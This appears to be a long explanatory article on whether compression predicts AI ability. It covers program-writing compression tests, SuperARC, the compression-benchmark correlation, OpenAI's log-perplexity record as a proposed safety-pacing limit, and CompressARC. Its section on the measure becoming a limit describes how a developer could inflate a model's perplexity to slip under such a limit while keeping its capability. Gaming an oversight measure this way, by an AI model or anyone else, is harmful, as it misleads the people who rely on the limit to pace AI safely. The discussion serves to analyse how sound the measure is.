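The team sorted 25 failed programs for each kind of data in the same way. On 8-bit speech and synthetic sequences, around nine in ten failures came from misapplied operations, such as repeating a number too many times. In one synthetic sequence that begins 140, 55, 142, 57, 144, 59, two rising runs alternate. The largest Llama wrote a program that put one run after the other instead of interleaving them.

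On text, about half of the failures were copies with mistakes in them. The largest Llama split one piece of speech into 17 short lists, then used some of them twice when putting the sequence back together.

A third kind of error occurred only on text. The models sometimes decoded the numbers, which were character codes, into English and wrote a program to convert the passage back into numbers. This was a good idea because a string is much shorter than a list of codes, with each letter taking one character instead of up to three digits and a comma. But for the passage about Jefferson Davis, the largest Llama recovered the English text without its opening space and had the program convert every capital to lower case. This counted as a complete failure.

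A lossless test has to be this strict, but the strictness hides differences between models. A program that mixes up two runs captures much more of the structure than one that prints random numbers, yet both score zero accuracy. A two-part code would separate them, because it could store an almost correct program along with a list of its errors.

### Longer reasoning

Asking the Llama models to describe their reasoning before writing the program (chain-of-thought prompting) made little difference. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points for the smallest model and 5.1 for the middle one, and rose by 2.1 for the largest. Nearly all of the largest model's gain came from MFCCs, where accuracy rose from 29.6 to 49.7 per cent. On 8-bit speech, DNA, text and synthetic data, it did slightly worse than without the prompting.

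OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering. To limit costs, the researchers tested it on only 500 pieces of each kind of data.

| | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran | 89.9% | 81.7% |
| Correct, among those that ran | 63.2% | 69.8% |
| Correct, overall | 56.5% | 57.2% |

o1-mini's programs were more often right when they ran, but fewer of them ran, so the overall accuracy was about the same. o1-mini did better on DNA (57.4 per cent) and 8-bit speech (42.0 per cent), and worse on text (44.4 per cent). On synthetic data, where patterns are certain to exist, it got 47.0 per cent right, only 2.3 points more than GPT-4o. The paper gives no precision for o1-mini, so its programs may have been shorter or longer than GPT-4o's.

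### SeqCoder

The smaller SeqCoder has 1.5 billion parameters, and the team first trained it on 200 billion tokens of public text and code. The larger one started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The team then trained both on the million pairs of synthetic sequences and programs.

On new synthetic sequences, the larger SeqCoder wrote correct programs 92.5 per cent of the time and reached a compression rate of 0.38, compared with 0.593 for gzip and 0.45 for language-model compression. The smaller one got 84.5 per cent right, nearly twice GPT-4o's accuracy. These are the only results in the paper where code-generating models beat gzip.

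On real data, neither SeqCoder model got more than 0.1 per cent of the pieces right. They could not even copy the data, which GPT-4o managed about half the time. Part of the reason is that none of the programs they were trained on could hold 128 patternless numbers, so copying such a piece would have required a kind of program they had never seen.

Evidently, longer inputs also disrupted even the part of the task that the smaller SeqCoder could do on short ones. A version trained on just 10,000 pairs reproduced all the numbers in a 16-number MFCC input 27.2 per cent of the time. When it received 128 numbers, more than 99 per cent of its programs went wrong within the first 16. Training on a million pairs reduced that figure only to 88.7 per cent.

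Yoran and colleagues also tried giving the smaller SeqCoder feedback from an interpreter. After each line of code, the interpreter ran the program so far and added the result as a comment, which the model could use when generating the next line. They compared three versions on 1,280 synthetic sequences and 1,280 MFCC sequences of 64 numbers each.

| Version | Synthetic, accuracy | MFCC, accuracy |
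|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.6% | 6.5% |
| Feedback in the training examples only | 77.6% | 8.6% |
| Feedback in training and during the test | 75.9% | 8.7% |

Feedback helped slightly on speech but hurt on synthetic data. One reason is that the comments took up most of the training text, leaving less for the programs. Another is that every training program was correct, so the model never saw a mistake being fixed and did not learn what to do when it saw an unwanted result.

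### How much depends on the program prior

SeqCoder's compression rate of 0.38 depends on the uniform prior, the team's rule for assigning bits to programs in its small language. For the smaller model, the same programs had a compression rate of 5.26 when stored as plain text, which made them more than five times the size of the data, and 0.59 when compressed with gzip.

The source of the difference is visible in a single line, `sequence_10 = concatenate(sequence_9, sequence_4)`, which has 49 characters, or 392 bits as plain text. If choosing a function takes 5 bits, as in the earlier worked example, the line takes about 11 bits under the uniform prior. The other 6 bits identify two of the nine previous lines. The brackets and spaces take no bits, and neither does the new sequence's name, which follows from the line's position.

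With gzip as the prior, the smaller model's programs did no better than gzip applied directly to the data. Both had a rate of about 0.59. The model had found the patterns in most of the sequences, but an inefficient encoding of the programs used up the bits this saved. To beat gzip, SeqCoder needed both a model that could find the patterns and a prior that matched how the team had generated them.

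The prior also makes it hard to compare SeqCoder's precision of 0.56 with GPT-4o's 1.65 on synthetic data, because the team measured the length of GPT-4o's Python programs after compressing them with gzip. If the 15.5 per cent of sequences that the smaller SeqCoder failed on count at their full size, its correct programs must average roughly 0.51 of the raw size under gzip, or 0.87 of what gzip achieves on the sequences themselves. That is still much better than GPT-4o's 1.65, although SeqCoder could also use ready-made functions whose definitions didn't count towards the length.

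This arithmetic takes gzip's rate on the whole megabyte, 0.593, as the standard for precision. The paper doesn't say whether precision uses that or gzip's result on each piece separately, but SeqCoder's figures fit only the whole megabyte. A precision of 0.56 makes the larger model's correct programs 0.56 × 0.593, or about 0.33, of the raw size. Adding the failures gives

0.925 × 0.33 + 0.075 × 1 = 0.38

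which is the published rate. With gzip's rate on separate short pieces, 0.943, the result would be 0.56. If the team used the same standard for the prompted models, their programs were competing with a compressor that could refer back to the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 256 pieces, while each program had to start afresh.

### gzip and language-model compression at different lengths

The team measured how compression by gzip and by its own 1.5-billion-parameter language model improves with longer pieces. The language model's compression rates exclude the model's weights and the bits for the commas between the numbers.

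| Data | Language model, 128 | gzip, 128 | Language model, 1,024 | gzip, 1,024 | gzip, 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 0.697 | 1.147 | 0.639 | 1.014 | 0.920 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 0.319 | 0.621 | 0.273 | 0.454 | 0.398 |
| Speech, MFCC | 0.739 | 1.250 | 0.698 | 0.974 | 0.903 |
| DNA | 0.750 | 1.182 | 0.662 | 0.894 | 0.714 |
| Text | 0.611 | 0.782 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.357 |
| Synthetic | 0.449 | 0.943 | 0.450 | 0.819 | 0.593 |

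The language model compresses every kind of data better than gzip when both get inputs of the same length. Longer inputs help gzip more, because it starts with no information about the data and needs earlier strings to refer back to. On 128-number pieces of 16-bit speech, MFCCs and DNA, gzip makes the data larger. On text, gzip with a whole megabyte of input does better than the language model with 1,024 numbers.

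The language model compressed text much less well than the 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which compressed enwik9 to 0.113 of its original size. Yoran and colleagues attribute this to their model receiving the text as decimal codes instead of letters. Training may matter too, since they describe their model as undertrained by the standards of the time.

gzip is also a weak standard for text. In Mahoney's test of starlit on the first megabyte of the Wikipedia file, the program reached a rate of about 0.20 even without its dictionary, not counting the decompressor. A code-generating model could beat gzip on text and still be far behind the best conventional compressors.

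### Checking the DNA figures

gzip's rate of 0.714 on DNA looks like a respectable result, but the team evidently counted the raw size at 3 bits per symbol, so the rate corresponds to 2.14 bits per base. Storing each base in 2 bits would do better, though it would lose the distinction between capitals and lower case.

gzip's result itself supports the 3-bit measure. If each symbol had counted as a full byte, 0.714 would have meant 5.7 bits per base. That is impossible for a working compressor with Huffman coding, which never needs more than about 3 bits per symbol for eight symbols.

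On the same measure, the language model's best DNA result is 1.99 bits per base. Specialised compressors such as GeCo3 reach about 1.5 on a human genome, but they can learn from the whole genome, and the results may differ in how lower-case letters were handled. Gzip uses 3.55 bits per base on single 128-base pieces, more than the 3 bits of the raw data.

### How piece length shapes the contest

The team tested the largest Llama on 2,000 pieces of 8-bit speech at each of four lengths, and the model did worse as the pieces got longer.

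| Length | Llama 405B, accuracy | Llama 405B, precision | gzip, compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.1% | 3.20 | 0.966 |
| 32 | 29.9% | 2.70 | 0.846 |
| 64 | 20.9% | 1.82 | 0.736 |
| 128 | 14.2% | 1.67 | 0.622 |

Precision improved with length because the fixed parts of a Python program, such as the name `output`, were spread over more numbers. But accuracy fell by more than two thirds. If each extra block of 16 numbers had carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy would have fallen further, from 47.1 per cent at length 16 to 0.24 per cent at length 128. Some failures on short pieces must therefore have had causes other than the number of values to copy, such as code that didn't run.

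Even a good program also saves little on short pieces, because its own code counts toward the compressed size. Suppose a program stores each 8-bit speech sample as a 4-bit difference from the previous one, and the code to restore the samples takes 60 bytes (480 bits) after compression. For 128 samples, the total is 512 + 480 = 992 bits, almost as many as the 1,024 bits of raw data. For 1,024 samples, it is 4,096 + 480 = 4,576 bits, compared with 8,192 bits of raw data, a rate of 0.56.

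The language model's rate of 0.319 on 128 samples shows that even a short piece of 8-bit speech is highly predictable, but mostly through tendencies that a short program can hardly exploit. So the models in the test could sometimes reproduce short pieces but could hardly compress them. They could have saved more on longer pieces, but they made too many mistakes.

### Later models

There appears to be no published rerun of the test with models from 2025 or 2026. In June 2026 the public leaderboard by Yoran and colleagues still listed only the original models, and some rows were mislabelled. One row labelled as the largest Llama had an accuracy of 36.4 per cent and a precision of 1.43, which are GPT-4o's results on 8-bit speech, and a compression rate of 0.398, which is gzip's. Another row listed SeqCoder with an accuracy of 44.7 per cent, which is GPT-4o's result on synthetic data. The paper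 is the safer source for all of these scores.

The low accuracies are weak evidence of what current models can do, because the models prompted in 2024 had one attempt at each piece and could not run their code. An agent that can run its program and compare the output with the data can easily catch miscounted repetitions and faulty copies. The GPT-6 Astra agents that Iachnyk and colleagues tested in 2026 could check their programs this way, and they wrote working compressors for files of up to 100 megabytes.

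Higher accuracy would not be enough to beat gzip, because a program that just contains a copy of the data is accurate but saves no bits. It would be useful to rerun the test on longer sequences and report how often the programs were shorter than the raw data. Yoran and colleagues suggest training models by reinforcement learning that rewards correct programs and favours short ones. This method needs no examples of the right answer.

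### SuperARC, a rival test

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, June 2026), also treats compression as evidence of understanding. It distinguishes statistical compression, such as gzip's, from what it calls recursive compression, which produces a rule that can regenerate the data and predict how they continue. In the paper's main test, a language model receives a short sequence of zeros and ones and has to give a formula that reproduces it.

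The test sorts correct answers into three types. The best express a rule. Others, called ordinal answers, list the positions of the ones, and the rest simply print the sequence. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of all answers that give a rule, list positions or print the sequence. Each δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much simpler the answers of that type are than the sequences. It comes from dividing the sequence's estimated complexity by the answer's and applying the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result below 1. An answer exactly as complex as the sequence gets a δ of 0.762, and one half as complex gets 0.964. A model that prints every sequence therefore scores about 0.762/100, or 0.008.

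The complexity estimates come from two related methods. The coding theorem method runs a very large number of tiny programs and records how often they output each short string. A string that many of them produce counts as simple. The block decomposition method cuts a longer sequence into short blocks, looks up the complexity of each, and combines the results, accounting for repeated blocks. Together they avoid gzip's weakness on short strings, although the estimates depend on the choice of tiny programs.

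These are some of the results on 100 binary sequences.

| Model | Gave a rule | Listed positions | Printed | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

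GPT-4.5 scored highest of the language models, even though it found no rules. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from general intelligence and that newer versions are often worse than older ones. In a separate experiment, they asked ChatGPT to write programs in several languages that output sequences of whole numbers. Most of its correct programs just contained the whole sequence and printed it, as the models' programs in the KoLMogorov Test did with real data.

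The scores are weak evidence that newer models are worse at finding patterns. Fifteen of the models got every answer wrong, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. Any of them could have earned 0.008 by printing the sequences, which is easy for a model that can write working software. More likely, they tried formulas and made mistakes, or the prompt or the grading didn't suit their answers. The score doesn't show which of these happened, and it ranks a failed attempt at a formula below a copy of the sequence. The team checked that the scores hardly depend on which of the 100 sequences it uses, but that doesn't show whether a different prompt would change them.

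The table in the paper gives a perfect score of 1.000 to the team's own complexity methods, which it groups with Hutter's AIXI as examples of superintelligence. According to the text, these methods "would achieve perfect scores" by design. But the same methods supply the complexity estimates behind the score, so their first place is not an independent result. The senior author, Hector Zenil, also has a commercial interest. He founded Oxford Immune Algorithmics, which applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*.

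The restriction to binary sequences also lowered the scores. The team tested the language models on 90 sequences of whole numbers too, and they did much better. The team attributes this to memorised sequences, such as the primes, and so left the whole-number results out of the main ranking. Memorisation is plausible, but a model might also find the rule more easily in whole numbers than in zeros and ones. Tests on new whole-number sequences with known rules could help to separate the two explanations.

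Two of the researchers, Ozelim and Zenil, have since developed a test that doesn't rely on approximate complexity. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) enumerates all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a very simple machine, whose five instructions move along a row of bits, flip a bit, or start and end a loop. In one task, a language model sees several inputs and outputs of a hidden program and has to predict the output for a new input. Since every program is known, the researchers can calculate the correct probabilities exactly. They keep the programs that fit the examples and give shorter ones more weight, which is Solomonoff induction restricted to small programs.

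The best of 105 language model configurations answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas scores on SuperARC were near zero. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 gave probabilities further from the exact calculated ones than a simple reference that picks 0, 1 or "end" at random at each step. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones.

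Ozelim and Zenil caution against treating this gap as evidence of irrationality. The models were told that a fixed program had produced the examples, but not which machine it ran on or how the test weighted short programs. A model with different but reasonable expectations about programs would lose marks even if it reasoned perfectly from the examples.

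## Whether better compression goes with greater ability: evidence from 2024 to 2026

The KoLMogorov Test and SuperARC set tasks that most of the tested models failed. A simpler way to look for a link between compression and intelligence is to measure how well existing language models compress ordinary text, then check whether the better compressors also do better at other tasks. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues did this with 31 models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using the same compression measure to track progress across the AI industry, and most of the newer evidence came from the debate that followed.

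### The models, texts and benchmarks

Huang and colleagues defined "intelligence" as the average score on a set of standard tests. They chose three areas of ability and paired each with a large collection of text on similar subjects.

| Area | Text to compress | Characters | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | web pages | 131 million | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
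| Coding | mainly Python code from GitHub | 98 million | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | mathematics preprints | 101 million | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math |

The benchmarks included TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school word problems). The texts dated from June to October 2023 and were the newest available at the time, so the models were less likely to have trained on them.

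Nineteen of the models were general-purpose, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and were tested in all three areas. Nine coding models and three mathematics models were tested only in their own area. All 31 were base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training adapts a model to questions and answers, which makes the model worse at predicting arbitrary text.

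### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Language models predict tokens, and each family of models cuts text into tokens in its own way, so bits per token are not comparable between families. Suppose that one model divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and needs 2.4 bits for each, while another divides it into 200 longer tokens and needs 2.8 bits for each. The second looks worse per token, but it encodes the passage in 560 bits and the first needs 600. Huang and colleagues therefore added up the bits for all the tokens and divided by the number of characters:

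bits per character = Σ −log₂ p(token) / number of characters

They also gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens. A longer context makes text easier to predict, so a model that could use one would have compressed better without scoring higher on the benchmarks, whose questions were short. The window moved forward 512 tokens at a time, which left nearly 1,400 earlier tokens to help predict each new stretch.

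### How closely the scores follow compression

The correlation over all 12 benchmarks and all three texts was −0.93, and the results for each area were similar. A correlation of −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as bits per character fell.

| Area | Correlation with average score | Typical error of the line | Weakest benchmark | Strongest benchmark |
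|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.935 | 1.9 points | HellaSwag, −0.881 | TriviaQA, −0.951 |
| Coding | −0.937 | 4.0 points | HumanEval, −0.903 | DS-1000, −0.946 |
| Mathematics | −0.953 | 3.1 points | MATH, −0.899 | SAT-Math, −0.933 |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compressed the web pages to 0.612 bits per character and averaged 51.1 on the knowledge benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter version compressed them to 0.527 bits per character and averaged 63.1, about 1.4 points higher for each 0.01 bits saved.

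The correlation is strongest when the text suits the test. It became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Even a mild mismatch weakened it. For MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks. For a test in which models solved word problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of Python and mathematics predicted the scores better than compression of either alone. The study therefore shows that compressing a certain kind of text well goes with doing well at tasks of that kind, not that compression measures one general ability.

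### Models off the line

All three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression would predict. Qwen 72B compressed the mathematics text to 0.415 bits per character and had an average score of 58.1, while Llemma 34B, a mathematical model, reached 0.416 bits and averaged only 42.3. Huang and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on the benchmark questions. To check, they examined the 20 per cent of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are high, the model has probably seen the question before. Qwen's results on GSM8K and MATH were very different from the other models', so Huang and colleagues excluded Qwen from the mathematics correlation.

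That is a sensible reason to leave out the Qwen models, but doing so makes the fit look better. With them included, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.89 instead of −0.953. DeepSeek's coding models also scored well above the line, and Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on private data resembling the tests. They couldn't confirm this, so they kept those models in.

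Some models also scored lower than their compression would predict. Jamba, a model from AI21, compressed the Python code better than DeepSeek-coder 6.7B (0.244 bits per character against 0.262) but scored 11.5 points lower. Jamba came out in 2024, after the date of the test code, so it may have been trained on some of that code. If so, this is the reverse of Qwen's case, because memorised text improved the compression figure instead of the score.

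The relationship between compression and benchmark scores also cannot stay linear at very low or very high scores. Falcon 7B got 1 per cent of the MATH problems right, and a worse compressor could hardly score lower. Huang and colleagues restricted their conclusion to well-trained models for this reason. At the other end, average accuracy on HellaSwag had already passed 80 per cent, which left little room to separate the best models.

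### Whether model size explains the correlation

Bigger models tend to do everything better, so size alone might produce a correlation between compression and scores. The published figures allow a rough check among models of similar size. Ten of the models tested on coding have between 6 and 7 billion parameters, and among them the correlation between bits per character on Python and the coding score is −0.96, slightly stronger than in the full set. Compression can also correctly predict that a smaller model will score higher. Code Llama 7B compressed Python to 0.268 bits per character and scored 32.7, while Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, reached only 0.287 bits and scored 30.4.

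The check gives a weaker result for knowledge and common sense. Across the seven general-purpose models of that size, the correlation is −0.81, which weakens to −0.67 without Mistral 7B, and seven models are too few to conclude much from.

In coding, then, training data may well explain the correlation, but size does not. Adding more Python to the training data makes a model better at both predicting Python and writing it. The compression figure still predicts the score, so it can be used to rank models, but a correlation can't establish that compressing better makes a model more able. Huang and colleagues call their result a "universal principle", which is too much to conclude from 31 models that all learned in much the same way. Seven of the 19 general-purpose models were Llamas.

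### A straight line or a logarithmic curve

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports a logarithmic relation between compression and code intelligence. The paper argues that earlier work wrongly treated code as a branch of ordinary language, even though code has a strict, unambiguous syntax and programmers express abstractions in explicit forms such as functions and classes.

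Suppose one model compresses code to 0.4 bits per character, a second to 0.2 and a third to 0.1. If the score rises linearly as bits per character fall, the step from the second model to the third adds half as much as the step from the first to the second. If the relation is logarithmic, the two steps add the same amount, because each halves the number of bits. One reason to expect a logarithmic relation for code is that much of it is routine. Once a model has learned to predict brackets, indentation and repeated names, the remaining bits lie mostly in the choices that decide whether a program works, so a small saving may reflect a larger gain in ability.

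Over a narrow range, though, a logarithmic curve is almost straight, and Huang and colleagues' Python figures run only from 0.225 to 0.393 bits per character. A logarithmic curve through the models at the two ends differs from a straight line through them by at most 3 points, which is less than the line's typical error of 4 points. Replacing bits per character with its logarithm changes the correlation by less than 0.005. Their data therefore fit both shapes equally well, and only a wider range of models could distinguish between them.

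The choice of tests also affects the shape of the curve. Benchmarks such as HumanEval mark a whole program as right or wrong. If a program depends on 20 choices and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will write a working program about 12 per cent of the time. That rises to 36 per cent if it gets each choice right 95 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent at 99 per cent. The curve would be steeper for longer programs, so two studies that used the same models but different tests could find different shapes.

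### OpenAI's log-perplexity record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He concludes that we can understand the pace of AI by tracking how fast the compressors improve. He proposes log-perplexity as a measure that developers could share, and publishes OpenAI's record for its base models on code from its own codebase that the company had kept out of their training.

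The proposal, described in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), was meant to improve safety. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

The unit is nats per token because the calculation uses natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The first column of figures below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from it. The typical probability is the geometric mean.

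| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| OpenAI's forecast for further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | about 0.50 |

The compressed size of the code fell by 23 per cent between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, a reduction that looks modest given how greatly the models' abilities changed.

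The forecast has a weak basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. Huang and colleagues could fit a line to benchmark scores, but OpenAI's record has only one data point for original mathematics, which is too few to fit a line. The proofs also came from a finished system, while the record gives the loss of the base model.

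### METR's analysis

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, but left an internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in a little over three years and then by about 0.12 in nine months. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

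The factor of seven is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR now puts it at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The main difficulty is estimating the slow rate before 2026. GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5, a larger drop than the fitted line gives for the whole period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, then differed little from it. The early record is therefore one drop followed by a long plateau, and a fit that started with GPT-4 would give an almost flat line and a far larger factor.

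The plateau also suggests a less dramatic explanation for the bend. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend coincides with a model, code-named Spud, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and caught up. gw claims that any other explanation has to be better than this one, but not that this is certainly what happened.

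Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its loss curve on 4 December, and the curve gives gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly. But if the whole industry had sped up sevenfold for the same reason, Anthropic's curve should bend more sharply than it does.

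### Ability that base-model loss does not show

OpenAI's models improved enormously during the plateau, while base-model loss barely changed. They learned to work through problems at length before answering, mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes after the training stage that base-model loss measures. The improvement shows in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that this reflected an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later.

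The exact cause of the acceleration is hard to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that three changes arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computing when answering, and models that write out their reasoning. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

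None of these changes has much effect on base-model loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Techkoll reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said large-scale reinforcement learning at the company brought big gains on the Epoch index but almost no change in loss. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

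The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss fell several times faster than before but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index changed pace at the same time. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its recent ones mostly from lower loss, its benchmark scores could have risen steadily throughout. The explanation is plausible, but METR presents it as a hypothesis in an unfinished note.

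This evidence also shows that the 2024 study is dated. Huang and colleagues used base models partly because many people believed that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and changes little afterwards. That belief was reasonable for the models of 2023, which mostly answered straight away, but it is no longer true of systems that reason for hours.

### How much ability can grow at a fixed loss

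Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, put a number on the missing part. The study, from November 2026, covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base model on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and then fitted

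capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The fit accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the index. The coefficient for release date, c, is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models had equally good base models, the one released a year later would therefore score about 7 points higher. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52 per cent) would have happened without any improvement in compression.

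Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' private models, which is far from certain. If there were such a limit, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to the later stages, which might then improve faster than they have so far. The release date also reflects everything else that changed over time, including any tendency to train more directly for the benchmarks in the index.

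Compression still strongly predicted ability among reasoning models from several developers once the fit allowed for the date. Base-model loss seems to measure a large share of a system's ability, but one that changes from year to year.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its test, because the code is private. Models are much less likely to have memorised private code than a public file such as enwik9. But outsiders have to trust that OpenAI kept the test code, and close copies of it, out of the training data for all 13 models. They also can't tell whether later models simply saw more code in the same style.

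OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, but this may not be a serious problem. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between compression and knowledge scores stopped growing stronger beyond about 3 million characters of text. Across three separate samples of 131 million characters, a model's result typically varied by about 0.002 bits per character. However, a sample of one company's code would be less diverse than one from the whole web, and could favour models whose training happened to cover that company's libraries and coding habits.

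Mowshowitz also raises the concern that the record may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on average, a model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 would have a log-perplexity of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A real improvement of 5 per cent would then look like no improvement, and part of the long plateau could be an artefact. Reporting bits per character or byte, as Huang and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

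The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's overall shape may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One reason to suspect this is that the test data are code, and developers have trained models on more and more code. Ivanov tested this with open models by measuring perplexity separately on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, using three datasets for each. The type of text made little difference to the main result, but agreement between individual datasets was sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's record uses only one dataset.

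### When the measure becomes a limit

Any published measure gives developers a reason to target the score itself. A company that wants to look advanced could lower its model's loss by training on text resembling the test. Under a common limit, a company would instead want an able model with a high perplexity.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A less obvious change would be to take a tenth of the probability away from every prediction and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Each likely token would keep 90 per cent of its probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. A model's log-perplexity would rise from 0.76 to about 0.865, cancelling 70 per cent of the improvement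 since GPT-4. Its ranking of the possible tokens would not change, so it would write the same text if it always chose the most likely token.

An inspector with access to the model could catch this trick, because the probabilities would no longer match how often the predictions came true. It would be harder to catch a company that left some kind of material out of pretraining and taught it later, when the loss no longer counted. Both tricks would make the figure misleading only as a measure of ability. It would still measure compression correctly, because a file compressed with the altered model would be larger.

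### CompressARC

The studies so far measure compression and ability separately and then compare them. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) instead presents CompressARC, a system that solves puzzles from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI by compressing them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid.

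CompressARC has no pretraining and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It applies the minimum description length principle, the idea behind two-part codes, and looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle. Suppose each output grid is the mirror image of its input. A grid of 10 by 10 squares in ten possible colours takes 332 bits to write out, so three output grids take almost 1,000. If an instruction to reflect the input takes 50 bits, using it in place of the three grids saves over 900. The same instruction also produces the missing grid, so finding the short description solves the puzzle. A description that fitted only the examples, such as a plain copy of them, would be longer and would not determine the missing grid.

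The system solves between about 20 and 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and about 4 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Language models trained on larger, specially chosen sets of puzzles do much better. But this system has never seen another puzzle, so solving even a fifth is remarkable, and the result can't come from memorised answers or sheer scale. It is the most direct evidence in this debate that searching for a shorter description can produce the ability to solve a new problem, not merely accompany it.

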